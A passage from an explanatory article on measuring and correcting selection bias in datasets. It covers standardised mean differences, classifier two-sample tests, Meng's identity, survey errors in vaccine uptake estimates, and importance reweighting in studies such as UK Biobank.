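| Share who were White | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 85.3% |

The troponin requirement produced SMDs of 0.3 for age, 0.3 for severity of illness and 0.2 for ethnicity. The share of White patients rose by 7.3 percentage points, while the share of Hispanic patients fell from 3.9% to 1.0%. Ellen and colleagues cite a study of more than 37 million emergency visits in which the odds of a troponin test were about 8% lower for Hispanic than for White patients. That difference is too small to explain the fall in the Hispanic share by itself. The hospitals that recorded troponin may have served different populations.

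The largest SMD in the example, 0.5 for severity, came from restricting the data to patients with sepsis. This does not indicate selection bias, because the imagined study is about sepsis and patients with sepsis are sicker than others in intensive care. An SMD alone does not show whether an exclusion defines the target population or makes the sample less representative of it.

The second example shows that comparing consecutive samples can hide a large difference. It starts with 94,458 stays in another intensive care database and keeps only each patient's first stay, leaving 65,366. It then drops 4,006 stays that lasted less than 12 hours or had no measurement of creatinine, a marker of kidney function. No SMD at either step exceeds 0.07, and Ellen and colleagues describe the effects as small.

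The last step removed only 6% of stays, so the rate of death in intensive care fell slightly, from 7.5% to 6.7%, an SMD of 0.03. But subtracting the published counts shows that 743 of the 4,006 dropped stays (18.5%) ended in death, almost three times the rate among the remaining stays. The SMD between the dropped and remaining stays is 0.36. Ellen and colleagues suggest that many of the shorter stays may have been for rapidly fatal illnesses. A model trained on the remaining data would have few such cases to learn from.

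They also suggest that an SMD above 0.1 between steps may indicate a meaningful change. If a step removes 5% of cases, the excluded cases would have to differ from the rest by about two standard deviations to produce an SMD of 0.1. Small changes can accumulate over several steps. In the sepsis example, the SMDs for age from one step to the next were 0.0, 0.1 and 0.3, but the SMD between the first and last samples was 0.43.

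Some studies report SMDs between their training and test sets, but these SMDs give no information about selection. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, the respiratory infection study mentioned earlier, the SMDs were at most 0.036, about what chance would produce in samples of that size.

The samples that the study excluded for incomplete testing came from younger people than the included samples did (mean age 22.4 against 26.6, SMD 0.16), and fewer of them were severe cases (4.9% against 24.1%, SMD 0.57). The SMD for severity is about 16 times the largest SMD between the training and test sets.

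Even so, adding the partially tested samples back lowered the model's average AUC by at most 0.010, from 0.770 to 0.761. This figure has the same weakness as an SMD between consecutive samples, because fully tested cases still dominated the average. The study also had to count the missing test results as negative or fill them in at random, so it could not measure how well the model worked for the excluded people.

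### Differences that averages hide

Two groups can have the same mean and still be very different. In the earlier example of three risk groups, removing the middle group raised the AUC. But the average risk was 50% among both the included and the excluded people, so the SMD for risk would have been 0.

The variance ratio, which is one group's variance divided by the other's, detects this kind of difference. A ratio of 1 means equal spread. For the ages in the first example, it is 196 / 256, or 0.77. A common rule, also from Rubin, is that ratios between 0.5 and 2 are acceptable. *Beyond the Mean* (Linden, 2026) traces this rule to simulations that William Cochran and Rubin published in 1973. In those simulations, when one group's variance was twice the other's, adjusting for a variable by linear regression could fail to remove the bias or could reverse it.

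A variable's spread matters when its relation to the outcome is curved, as in the earlier example of body temperature. A group with more extreme temperatures will have more deaths, even if its average temperature is normal. Linden simulated a similar situation, in which a variable had the same expected mean in every group but a different spread, and the outcome depended on the variable's square. An analysis that assumed a straight-line relation gave biased results, and comparing means could not have revealed why.

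Austin found differences in variance in the Canadian data after matching patients who received a statin with similar patients who did not. The largest standardised mean difference (SMD) among 24 variables was 0.03. White blood cell count had an SMD of 0.006, but its variance was 26% higher in the treated group. Six of the 11 continuous variables had variance ratios outside the range that chance would usually produce. A more flexible matching model brought ten of the 11 ratios to between 0.93 and 1.03.

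The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares whole distributions. It is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that fall at or below any given value of a variable. If the ages in the first example follow bell curves, the gap is largest at about age 55. About 31% of the included patients and 50% of the excluded ones are that age or younger, so the statistic is 0.19. Linden cites simulations that support 0.1 as a practical limit.

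Two groups can satisfy all three rules and still differ in distribution. In *Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting*, Linden analysed a telephone support programme for people with heart failure. The 766 participants had chosen to enrol, so comparing them with the 5,141 non-participants resembles comparing people inside and outside a dataset. Linden weighted both groups to make them more alike (a later section explains this method), then examined a score that predicts future health costs and an index of other illnesses.

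| | Unweighted | First weighting | Improved weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost score** | | | |
| SMD | 0.191 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Variance ratio | 1.077 | 0.807 | 1.096 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.038 |
| **Illness index** | | | |
| SMD | 0.211 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| Variance ratio | 0.967 | 0.801 | 1.060 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.033 |

After the first weighting, every figure was within its usual limit. Linden then ran permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the labels "participant" and "non-participant" and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. The remaining differences in both variables were unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.002 to 0.009. The improved weighting allowed for curved relations between the two variables and participation. It roughly halved the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics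 but hardly changed the SMDs, and the permutation tests no longer showed clear differences.

These p-values depend on sample size, and Linden warns that they also depend on how the test handles the weights. The halved statistics are better evidence because they show that a closer match was possible even after the data had met every threshold. The improvement made little practical difference in this case. Hospital admissions per patient fell by 0.112 less among participants than among non-participants under the first weighting, and by 0.124 less under the improved one.

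### Combinations, relevance and unrecorded variables

Comparing one variable at a time can miss an unusual combination. Suppose that a study includes 1,000 people and excludes another 1,000:

| | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Older women | 100 | 400 |
| Younger women | 400 | 100 |
| Older men | 400 | 100 |
| Younger men | 100 | 400 |

Half of the included people and half of the excluded people are women, and half of each group are older, so the standardised mean differences (SMDs) for sex and age group are both 0. Variance ratios and Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics for these two variables would not reveal a problem either. But older women make up 10% of the included people and 40% of the excluded, which gives an SMD of 0.74. A model trained on this dataset would have few examples of older women, although the usual table of characteristics would look balanced.

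Austin simulated a treatment that had no effect, in which people's chance of treatment depended on two variables and on their product. Matching without the product left SMDs of only 0.04 for the two variables but 0.45 for the product, and the treatment appeared to change the outcome by 0.35 units. Including the product in the matching reduced this false effect to 0.02.

Researchers can also calculate SMDs for the products of pairs of variables, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Austin's 24 variables form 276 pairs, and with that many comparisons some SMDs will look large by chance. The next section covers measures that use many variables at once.

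An SMD also doesn't measure how much a variable matters for the outcome. Suppose the risk of death rises by 1 percentage point per standard deviation of one variable and by 20 points per standard deviation of another. An SMD of 0.5 on the first corresponds to a 0.5-point difference in risk, while an SMD of 0.08 on the second corresponds to a 1.6-point difference, yet only the first variable would exceed the usual thresholds. Even a large difference in an important variable may not bias a model's predictions if selection depends only on the inputs and the model has the right form.

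The most serious limitation of SMDs is that they can only compare recorded variables. *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* found no significant differences in age, sex or major illnesses between its included patients and the 12 it had excluded for missing information, and took this as a sign that the data were probably missing at random. With only 12 excluded patients, even an SMD of 0.5 would not have been significant. More importantly, comparing recorded variables can't show whether data are missing at random, however many patients there are. The variables can differ greatly between the two groups when data are missing at random, and they can match exactly when data are missing not at random, as they did for the tested and untested people with a normal examination in the earlier example of 1,000 people.

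## How is imbalance measured across many variables, and what does it say about error?

In the previous section's example of four groups, older women made up 10% of the included people and 40% of the excluded, but checking one variable at a time missed this difference. A machine learning model can look for differences across all the variables at once. If it can guess from people's characteristics whether they are in the dataset, the included and excluded people must differ.

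### The classifier test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure, and *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to work by Friedman in the early 2000s. It has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of included and excluded cases and label each by its group.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
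3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the group from the recorded variables.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the result to expect if the groups are alike.

If the groups are alike, each prediction has a 50% chance of being correct, and the accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 / (2√n) for n test cases. With 1,000 test cases, 95% of results would fall between 46.9% and 53.1%, so an accuracy above 53.1% is evidence that the groups differ.

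In the four-group example, a classifier that learns every combination of sex and age would be right about 80% of the time. A logistic regression with one term each for sex and age, but none for their product, would stay at 50%. An accuracy near chance can therefore mean either that the groups are alike or that the classifier was too simple. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a more flexible classifier finds more kinds of difference but needs more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls the method unsuitable for small datasets for this reason.

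Accuracy is misleading if the groups differ in size. When 90% of cases are included, a classifier that always guesses "included" is right 90% of the time. Researchers can use equal numbers of cases from each group, as above, or report the classifier's AUC, which medical papers call the C-statistic.

The test can also show where the groups differ. The classifier gives each case a probability of being included, and the cases with the lowest probabilities are the kinds that the dataset lacks. In the example, these would be older women and younger men. After adjustment for the equal group sizes, the classifier's probabilities estimate the selection probabilities.

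### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two groups without training a classifier. The researcher chooses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two cases. If the groups are alike, a case should on average be as similar to members of the other group as to members of its own. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

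where x and x′ are two independent random draws from the included cases, and z and z′ are two from the excluded cases.

For the four groups, let k be 1 if two people have the same sex and age group and 0 otherwise. Two included people match with probability 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.34, and so do two excluded people. An included and an excluded person match with probability 0.16, so MMD² is 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.32 = 0.36. If k instead counts how many of the two characteristics match, its average is 1 for all three pairings and MMD² is 0, because this kernel compares only the means of each characteristic, which are the same for included and excluded people.

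For numerical variables, researchers often compute maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that falls smoothly with distance. With unlimited data, this detects any difference in distribution, but in a real sample the differences it detects depend on the chosen distance scale. The result is also harder to interpret than a classifier accuracy of 80%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the methods on machine learning conference papers. Their neural-network classifier test distinguished papers on Bayesian inference from papers on deep learning in every trial, while MMD did so in 91% of trials and a faster approximation to MMD in 26%.

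A simpler measure, the Mahalanobis balance, extends the standardised mean difference (SMD) to several variables. It accounts for correlations, so two nearly identical variables don't count twice. *Evaluation and comparison of covariate balance metrics in studies with time-dependent confounding* (Adenyo, Guertin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a limit of 0.01 per variable. For a single variable, the measure equals the squared SMD, so this limit corresponds to the usual SMD limit of 0.1. But the Mahalanobis balance compares only means, so it would be 0 in the four-group example.

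### Telling image datasets apart

Computer vision researchers have used the classifier test to compare whole datasets. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, against 8% by chance. On cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. One dataset had a high share of side views, and another had many racing cars.

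Torralba and Efros could not compare the datasets with the target population, since nobody has a random sample of everything people see. But if two datasets differ, at least one must differ from the population both are supposed to represent.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks and three much larger collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), and CC and DataComp (captioned images from the wider internet). The network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where chance would give 33.3%. Twenty researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

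As a control, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three artificial datasets. Networks could memorise which set each training image belonged to, but on new images their accuracy stayed at about 33%. The high scores in the main experiment therefore reflect real differences between the collections.

Those differences may have little to do with what the images show. Liu and He had tried to rule out technical traces by blurring the images, adding noise and altering colours, none of which reduced accuracy below 75%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that one trace survived these changes. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing an image to the network's standard size leaves a faint pattern that depends on the original size.

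Saleknia and Sabokrou gave meaningless computer-generated textures to three networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from. Of 1,000 textures at a size common in DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When the researchers resized every image twice to disrupt the pattern left by resizing, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. Networks trained only on the distortions that resizing causes reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly better than networks trained on the images themselves.

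They then measured differences in content by sorting the images into three clusters, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Even with the most favourable matching of clusters to datasets, only 47% of images were in the cluster matched to their own dataset. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that most of the apparent difference in content disappears.

That conclusion is too strong. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features reached 67%, although it may have used leftover traces of image size. Clustering finds the most prominent groupings, such as portraits and landscapes, and two datasets can contain both in very different proportions. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also reports that networks could still identify the three collections from object outlines, or from boxes marking their positions. Image size clearly explains part of the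 84.7%, and content probably explains some of the rest.

### Easy separation and worse predictions

If one hospital's scanner printed a small mark in the corner of every image, a classifier could use the mark to separate that hospital's images from all others perfectly. But a model that ignores the mark would diagnose patients just as well at that hospital as at the others.

Models do perform worse when they move from one of the image datasets to another. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find images containing cars and measured average precision, which is high when images with cars rank above images without them. The mean was 53.4% on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the others. Liu and He trained networks to recognise altered versions of the same image, and the network trained on a given dataset always did best on that dataset.

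But performance does not always fall on a different dataset. Torralba and Efros's classifier for people, trained on the ImageNet dataset, had an average precision of 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% across the other five datasets. Two of those five were easy, with scores of 61.0% and 76.7%, while the other three had scores of 9% to 12%. Comparing classifiers on the same test images is fairer. A classifier trained on another dataset, Caltech-101, scored 22.5% on ImageNet's test images, slightly more than the classifier trained on ImageNet.

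Conversely, a classifier test can miss a difference that matters. If 2% of the excluded patients have a condition that no included patient has, even the best classifier may reach only 51% accuracy, which is too close to chance to detect with 1,000 test cases. A diagnostic model could still be wrong about every patient with that condition.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that selection causes in an average. Let G be any quantity that each case has, such as 1 if a model classifies the case correctly and 0 if not. Then

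sample mean of G − population mean of G = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ,

where f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of G in the population, and ρ is the correlation in the population between G and the selection indicator S.

The derivation starts with the sample mean of G, which is the population average of S × G divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of G leaves the covariance of S and G divided by f. Since S is 1 for a fraction f of cases and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √[f(1 − f)], so the covariance is ρ × √[f(1 − f)] × σ. Dividing by f gives the formula, which requires no assumption about how selection happened.

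Suppose that a developer tests a model on 10,000 cases from a population of 1,000,000, so f is 0.01. If ρ is 0.005 and σ is 0.4, the error is

0.005 × √99 × 0.4 = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. A standard deviation of 0.4 is what a model with 80% accuracy would have, so this model would appear to have 82%, an error well beyond the usual margin of less than 0.8 points.

In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that people the model gets right are about 14% more likely to be in the sample than people it gets wrong. The model is right about 800,000 people, of whom about 8,200 are in the sample, and wrong about 200,000, of whom about 1,800 are. In a simple random sample from this population, ρ would typically be about 0.001 above or below zero.

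Meng also calculates an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error:

n_eff ≈ f / [(1 − f) × ρ²].

In the example this is about 400, so the 10,000 selected cases give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) distinguishes this measure from the more common effective sample size for weighted data, which measures lost precision but not any remaining bias.

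The effective sample size depends on the fraction of the population sampled, not on the number of cases. Meng estimated from a survey of the 2016 US election that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, whose voters were less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would also be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a related pattern in a 2024 election poll. The poll's errors in Trump's vote share exceeded 10 standard errors in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but were within the normal range in Vermont and Wyoming.

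Collecting more data in the same way does not necessarily reduce the error. If the developer in the example tests 20,000 people, and people the model gets right are still 14% more likely to be included, the measured accuracy stays at 82%. The correlation rises to about 0.007, and the effective sample size remains about 400.

The main practical limitation is that nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because S equals 1 for everyone in it. The calculation requires the population mean from another source.

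### The vaccine surveys

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with the US government's count of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
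| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. This is plausible because a random sample of 10 people has a standard error of 16 percentage points when half the population is vaccinated. The Facebook survey's own margins of error were too small to see on a graph. The margins of the much smaller Axios-Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

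All three surveys had already weighted their respondents to resemble the population on some variables. The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Census survey weighted by both but was still wrong by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the respondents may also have differed from the population in their politics or in how many lived in rural areas. The Facebook and Census surveys did not weight for either.

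The calculation attributes all of the error to ρ, including error from any false answers, so it does not isolate the effect of selection. The official count could also be wrong, but Bradley and colleagues found similar results when they allowed for errors of 5% and 10% in it.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination. It argues that the survey was meant to detect local trends quickly, and that for problems such as deciding where to send resources, its effective sample size was in the thousands or tens of thousands a week. Effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated, so both figures can be right. The evidence on trends and local differences is mixed. The survey overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, and in March its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official one (a rank correlation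 of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlation was 0.78.

A related Facebook survey did worse in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that it overestimated the first-dose vaccination rate by an average of 37 points, compared with 14 for a survey about a tenth of its size. But small surveys are not reliably better. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points.

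### Which imbalances matter

In Meng's identity, ρ is the correlation between selection and the particular quantity being averaged. For a model's measured performance, that quantity is its loss. If data are missing at random, the error in the measured loss is

Cov[π(X), ℓ(X)] / f,

where π(X) is the selection probability for inputs X, and ℓ(X) is the model's average loss on cases with those inputs. The classifier test and MMD detect variation in π(X), but they use no information about ℓ(X).

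In the earlier example of groups A and B, a classifier given equal numbers of cases from the test set and the population could tell which source a case came from with at most 70% accuracy. With this same imbalance, the test set overstated accuracy by ten percentage points for the model that was right for 95% of group A and 70% of group B, but gave the correct accuracy for the model that did equally well in both groups.

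The classifier test does set an upper limit on the error. If a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier at separating the dataset from the target population, and data are missing at random, then

error in measured accuracy ≤ (2a − 1) × (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy),

where the last two terms are the model's accuracy on the kinds of case it handles best and worst. Here the limit is 0.4 × 25 points, or ten points, which is exactly the first model's error. An actual classifier may fall short of the best possible one, so a result near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier was flexible and had plenty of data.

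Adenyo and colleagues tested how well eight balance measures track bias in studies of treatments. They simulated patients who could receive a treatment at two points in time, weighted them to remove varying amounts of imbalance between the treated and untreated, and compared the remaining imbalance with the error in the estimated effect. In the basic scenario, six of the measures, including the standardized mean difference (SMD) and the Mahalanobis balance, explained 93% to 94% of the variation in bias.

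All eight measures did poorly when the groups differed greatly on variables that had no effect on the outcome, and when some patients dropped out, which is a form of selection. The measures compared treated with untreated patients among those who remained, so they did not directly show how the dropouts differed.

The C-statistic, the one of the eight measures most like the classifier test, tracked bias less well than most of the others. Average bias was 0.11 under one set of weights and 0.02 under another. The average SMD for the first treatment also fell, from 0.32 to 0.11, but the C-statistic, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, stayed at 0.54.

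Removing as much imbalance as possible may make a model worse. In their lending data, Kozodoi and colleagues found that reducing sampling bias slightly could improve predictions considerably, but focusing too much on removing it made predictions less accurate. They attribute this to the noise that corrections add when the selection process isn't known exactly.

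## How does reweighting correct for selection, and when does it fail?

If a dataset has too few cases of some kind, an analyst can make those few count for more. The importance weight of a case with inputs x is how common such cases are in the target population divided by how common they are in the data:

w(x) = P(X = x) / P(X = x | S = 1).

By Bayes' rule, this equals

w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | X = x),

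so a kind of case that was half as likely as average to enter the data gets a weight of 2.

To see why the weights work, let ℓ(x) be a model's average loss in the target population on cases with inputs x. If data are missing at random, the selected cases with inputs x have the same average loss. The weighted average loss in the data is then

E[w(X) × loss | S = 1] = Σ P(x | S = 1) × w(x) × ℓ(x) = Σ P(x) × ℓ(x) = E[loss],

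where the sum runs over all kinds of case. The term P(x | S = 1) cancels only if it is above zero for every kind of case in the target population, which is the overlap condition. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state the same identity for any function of the inputs and outcome, so the weights can also correct an average outcome or a correlation.

In the earlier example of groups A and B, group A made up 90% of the test cases but 50% of the population. Its weight is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.556, and group B's is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The weighted accuracy is

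0.9 × 0.556 × 95% + 0.1 × 5 × 70% = 82.5%,

which is the model's true accuracy in the population.

The correction costs precision because half of the answer now depends on a tenth of the cases. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size of weighted data:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

Kish's effective sample size equals n / (1 + the variance of the weights) when the weights average 1. If 900 of 1,000 test cases have a weight of 0.556 and the other 100 have a weight of 5, the effective sample size is 360. Unlike Meng's effective sample size, it reflects only precision, not bias.

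Kish's formula is also approximate, because it ignores any link between the weights and the losses. The model's losses vary more in group B, where the weights are large, so the weighted accuracy is about as precise as one measured on 270 randomly sampled cases. Its margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the unweighted accuracy, which was biased.

### Where the weights come from

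Analysts seldom know the selection probabilities, so they have to estimate the weights. If the database still holds the excluded cases, they can fit a model of the selection probability, such as a logistic regression of S on X, and weight each included case by the inverse of its predicted probability. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in a sepsis study, *LVEF-defined septic cardiomyopathy modifies the association between the prognostic nutritional index*. Only 1,976 of 17,076 eligible patients had the heart ultrasound and blood tests that the study needed. Weighting reduced the largest SMD between the included patients and the others from 0.580 to 0.081.

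Often the excluded people left no records, but a separate sample of the target population exists, such as a census extract. The analyst can then combine the two sources and train a classifier to tell them apart, as in the classifier test. If q(x) is the predicted probability that a case with inputs x comes from the dataset, the weight is

w(x) = [(1 − q(x)) / q(x)] × (size of dataset / size of population sample).

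Suppose the analyst adds 1,000 random people from the population to the 1,000 test cases. Group A then has 900 people from the test set and 500 from the population sample, so its weight is 500 / 900, or 0.556. Group B has 100 and 500, so its weight is 5. Using 1 / q(x) here would be a mistake because group B would make up 30% of the weighted data, as it does in the two sources combined, instead of 50%, as it does in the population.

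Kernel mean matching weights each case in the dataset without using a classifier. It chooses the weights so that the weighted data differ as little as possible from the population sample, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, describe related methods that minimise other measures of difference, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

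When the only information about the population is a set of published totals, raking can adjust the weights to match one total at a time. Suppose 1,000 survey respondents include 400 women and 200 men with degrees, and 200 women and 200 men without degrees. The census says that 50% of people are women and 30% are graduates. Multiplying the women's weights by 0.83 and the men's by 1.25 gives the right share of women. Adjusting the share of graduates then lowers the share of women to 45%, so the analyst adjusts for sex again and repeats both steps until both shares match the census.

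Entropy balancing finds the weights that match all the totals while staying as close to equal as possible. For simple categories like these, it gives the same weights as raking. It can also match the mean and variance of a continuous variable such as age.

Both methods can miss combinations of traits that are over- or underrepresented. In the earlier example of four groups, older women made up 10% of the included people and 25% of everyone eligible, but the shares of women and of older people were already correct. Raking to those two totals would leave every weight at 1. Weighting to a published total for older women would give each of them a weight of 2.5.

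| Method | What it needs to know about the target population |
|---|---|
| Model of the selection probability | The inputs of excluded as well as included cases |
| Classifier | The inputs of a representative sample, recorded in the same way as in the dataset |
| Kernel mean matching | The same as for a classifier |
| Raking | Totals for each category of each variable |
| Entropy balancing | Totals, means or other published averages |

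If data are missing at random, none of these methods needs outcomes from the target population. Fang and colleagues require a small labelled sample from that population because their method also allows the relation between inputs and outcomes to differ between the training data and the target population.

### Trimming large weights

A single case can dominate a weighted average. If one case among 1,000 carries a fifth of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 25. Analysts therefore often trim the weights by reducing any above a chosen limit to that limit. Zhang and colleagues study a gentler alternative, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, and a power of 1 leaves them unchanged.

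Both methods bring back part of the bias, as the two-group example shows:

| Weighting | Weight for A | Weight for B | Measured accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 92.5% | 1,000 |
| Square root of each weight | 0.75 | 2.24 | 88.8% | 800 |
| Trimmed at 3 | 0.56 | 3 | 85.6% | 543 |
| Full | 0.56 | 5 | 82.5% | 360 |

Whether to trim the weights depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 test cases, the full weights are better, because their typical sampling error is 2.3 percentage points, while trimming alone adds a bias of 3.1 points. With 100 test cases, only ten of which come from group B, trimming reduces the typical error from 7.3 points to 6.4, even including the bias it adds.

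It is sensible to report results with and without trimming. Wang and colleagues trimmed their weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles and found similar estimates, so their result did not depend on a few extreme weights.

Analysts should also recalculate the SMDs after weighting, using the final, trimmed weights. A large remaining SMD shows that the model of selection was too simple or that the weights were trimmed too much. Small SMDs are weaker evidence that the weighting worked, since the weights were designed to balance those same variables.

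### Participation in UK Biobank

UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 491,268 participants with 687,491 people from a 5% sample of the 2011 census, restricted to the ages and areas that UK Biobank had invited. Its model of who took part started with 4,820 predictors, made from characteristics such as birth year, education, region and health, and from pairs of them. A procedure called LASSO then removed the predictors that contributed little.

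Region was one of the strongest predictors of taking part. Participants were also older, healthier, better educated and more likely to own their homes than the people invited. The table gives the published averages and the SMDs calculated from them.

| | Eligible population | Participants | Weighted participants | SMD before | SMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
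| Home owners | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% | 0.13 | 0.03 |

A harder test is whether the weights also correct the relations between variables. In the census sample, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, but among UK Biobank participants the gap was only 30 points. Some relations changed direction. People born before 1950 were about five points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely in UK Biobank.

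Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in relations between yes-or-no variables and 78% in relations between other variables. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the same variables were used to build the weights. When van Alten and colleagues re-estimated the weights without the two variables in each relation, the average reduction was about 69%, which better indicates how the weights might perform on variables that the census doesn't record.

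Weighting changed most associations between lifestyle and death only slightly, but it had a large effect on the one for physical activity. Before weighting, people who did no physical activity had a death rate 1.34 times that of people who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, the ratio was 2.03. The census has no figures on exercise and death that could confirm the new estimate, but the change shows how much a conclusion can depend on who volunteers.

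The spread of the weights implied an effective sample size of 200,810. Calculating it separately for each relation gave an average of 156,698, or 32% of the participants, so the weights alone overstated the effective sample size, as in the two-group example.

In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) built another set of weights from the Health Survey for England, which, unlike the census, records smoking and body mass index. Only 64% to 68% of the people approached took part in the survey, compared with 95% for the census. Van Alten and colleagues argue that such a survey may be unrepresentative, but the 2023 study found that the Health Survey closely matched the census on the variables it could compare. Schoeler and colleagues' weights averaged 1 and ranged from 0.02 to 50, so some participants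 counted 2,500 times as much as others.

Schoeler and colleagues also had an unusual check on their weights: genetic variants outside the sex chromosomes should not predict whether a person is male or female. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, another study of UK Biobank participants' genes, notes that these variants do predict sex in datasets that people actively choose to join, but not in datasets with more passive enrolment. This is probably because genes influence willingness to take part differently in men and women.

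In UK Biobank, these variants accounted for 2.1% of the variation in sex before weighting and 1.2% afterwards. The weighted estimate is compatible with zero, although weighting also made it less precise. Of 49 variants that an earlier study of volunteers had linked to sex, 18 had a significantly weaker association after weighting and three had a significantly stronger one. Weighting therefore seems to have removed some, but probably not all, of the bias that volunteering created.

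### Gaps that weights cannot fill

If the test set contained nobody from group B, reweighting could not recover the model's accuracy in that group. The 1,000 cases from group A would all have the same weight, so the effective sample size would be 1,000, and the measured accuracy would be 95%. Every check based only on the weights can therefore miss a lack of overlap. Analysts have to look for kinds of case that are in the target population but not in the data. Reweighting did little for the credit data of Kozodoi and colleagues because of such gaps.

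Weighting also doesn't remove bias from unrecorded causes of selection. Wang and colleagues balanced every recorded variable in their sepsis study, but they acknowledge that doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for ordering a heart scan. The weights that Schubert and colleagues calculated from heart tracings alone failed for the same reason. Schoeler and colleagues point out that an unrecorded cause leaves less bias if the recorded variables are good substitutes for it.

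A Norwegian study could measure how much bias remained after reweighting, because national registers also covered people who did not take part. Rayner, Hannigan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases*, studied 296,987 mothers who were probably invited to a long-term study of families. About 29% returned the first questionnaire, and 12.5% returned another one eight years later. Rayner and colleagues estimated the chance of taking part from 221 social and geographical variables, then compared the weighted results with the true values for all the mothers.

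| Sample and weights | Average SMD from the population | Average error in relations between variables |
|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire, unweighted | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| First questionnaire, weighted | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Eight-year questionnaire, unweighted | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Eight-year questionnaire, weighted for both stages | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Eight-year questionnaire, weighted for dropout only | 0.16 | 0.06 |

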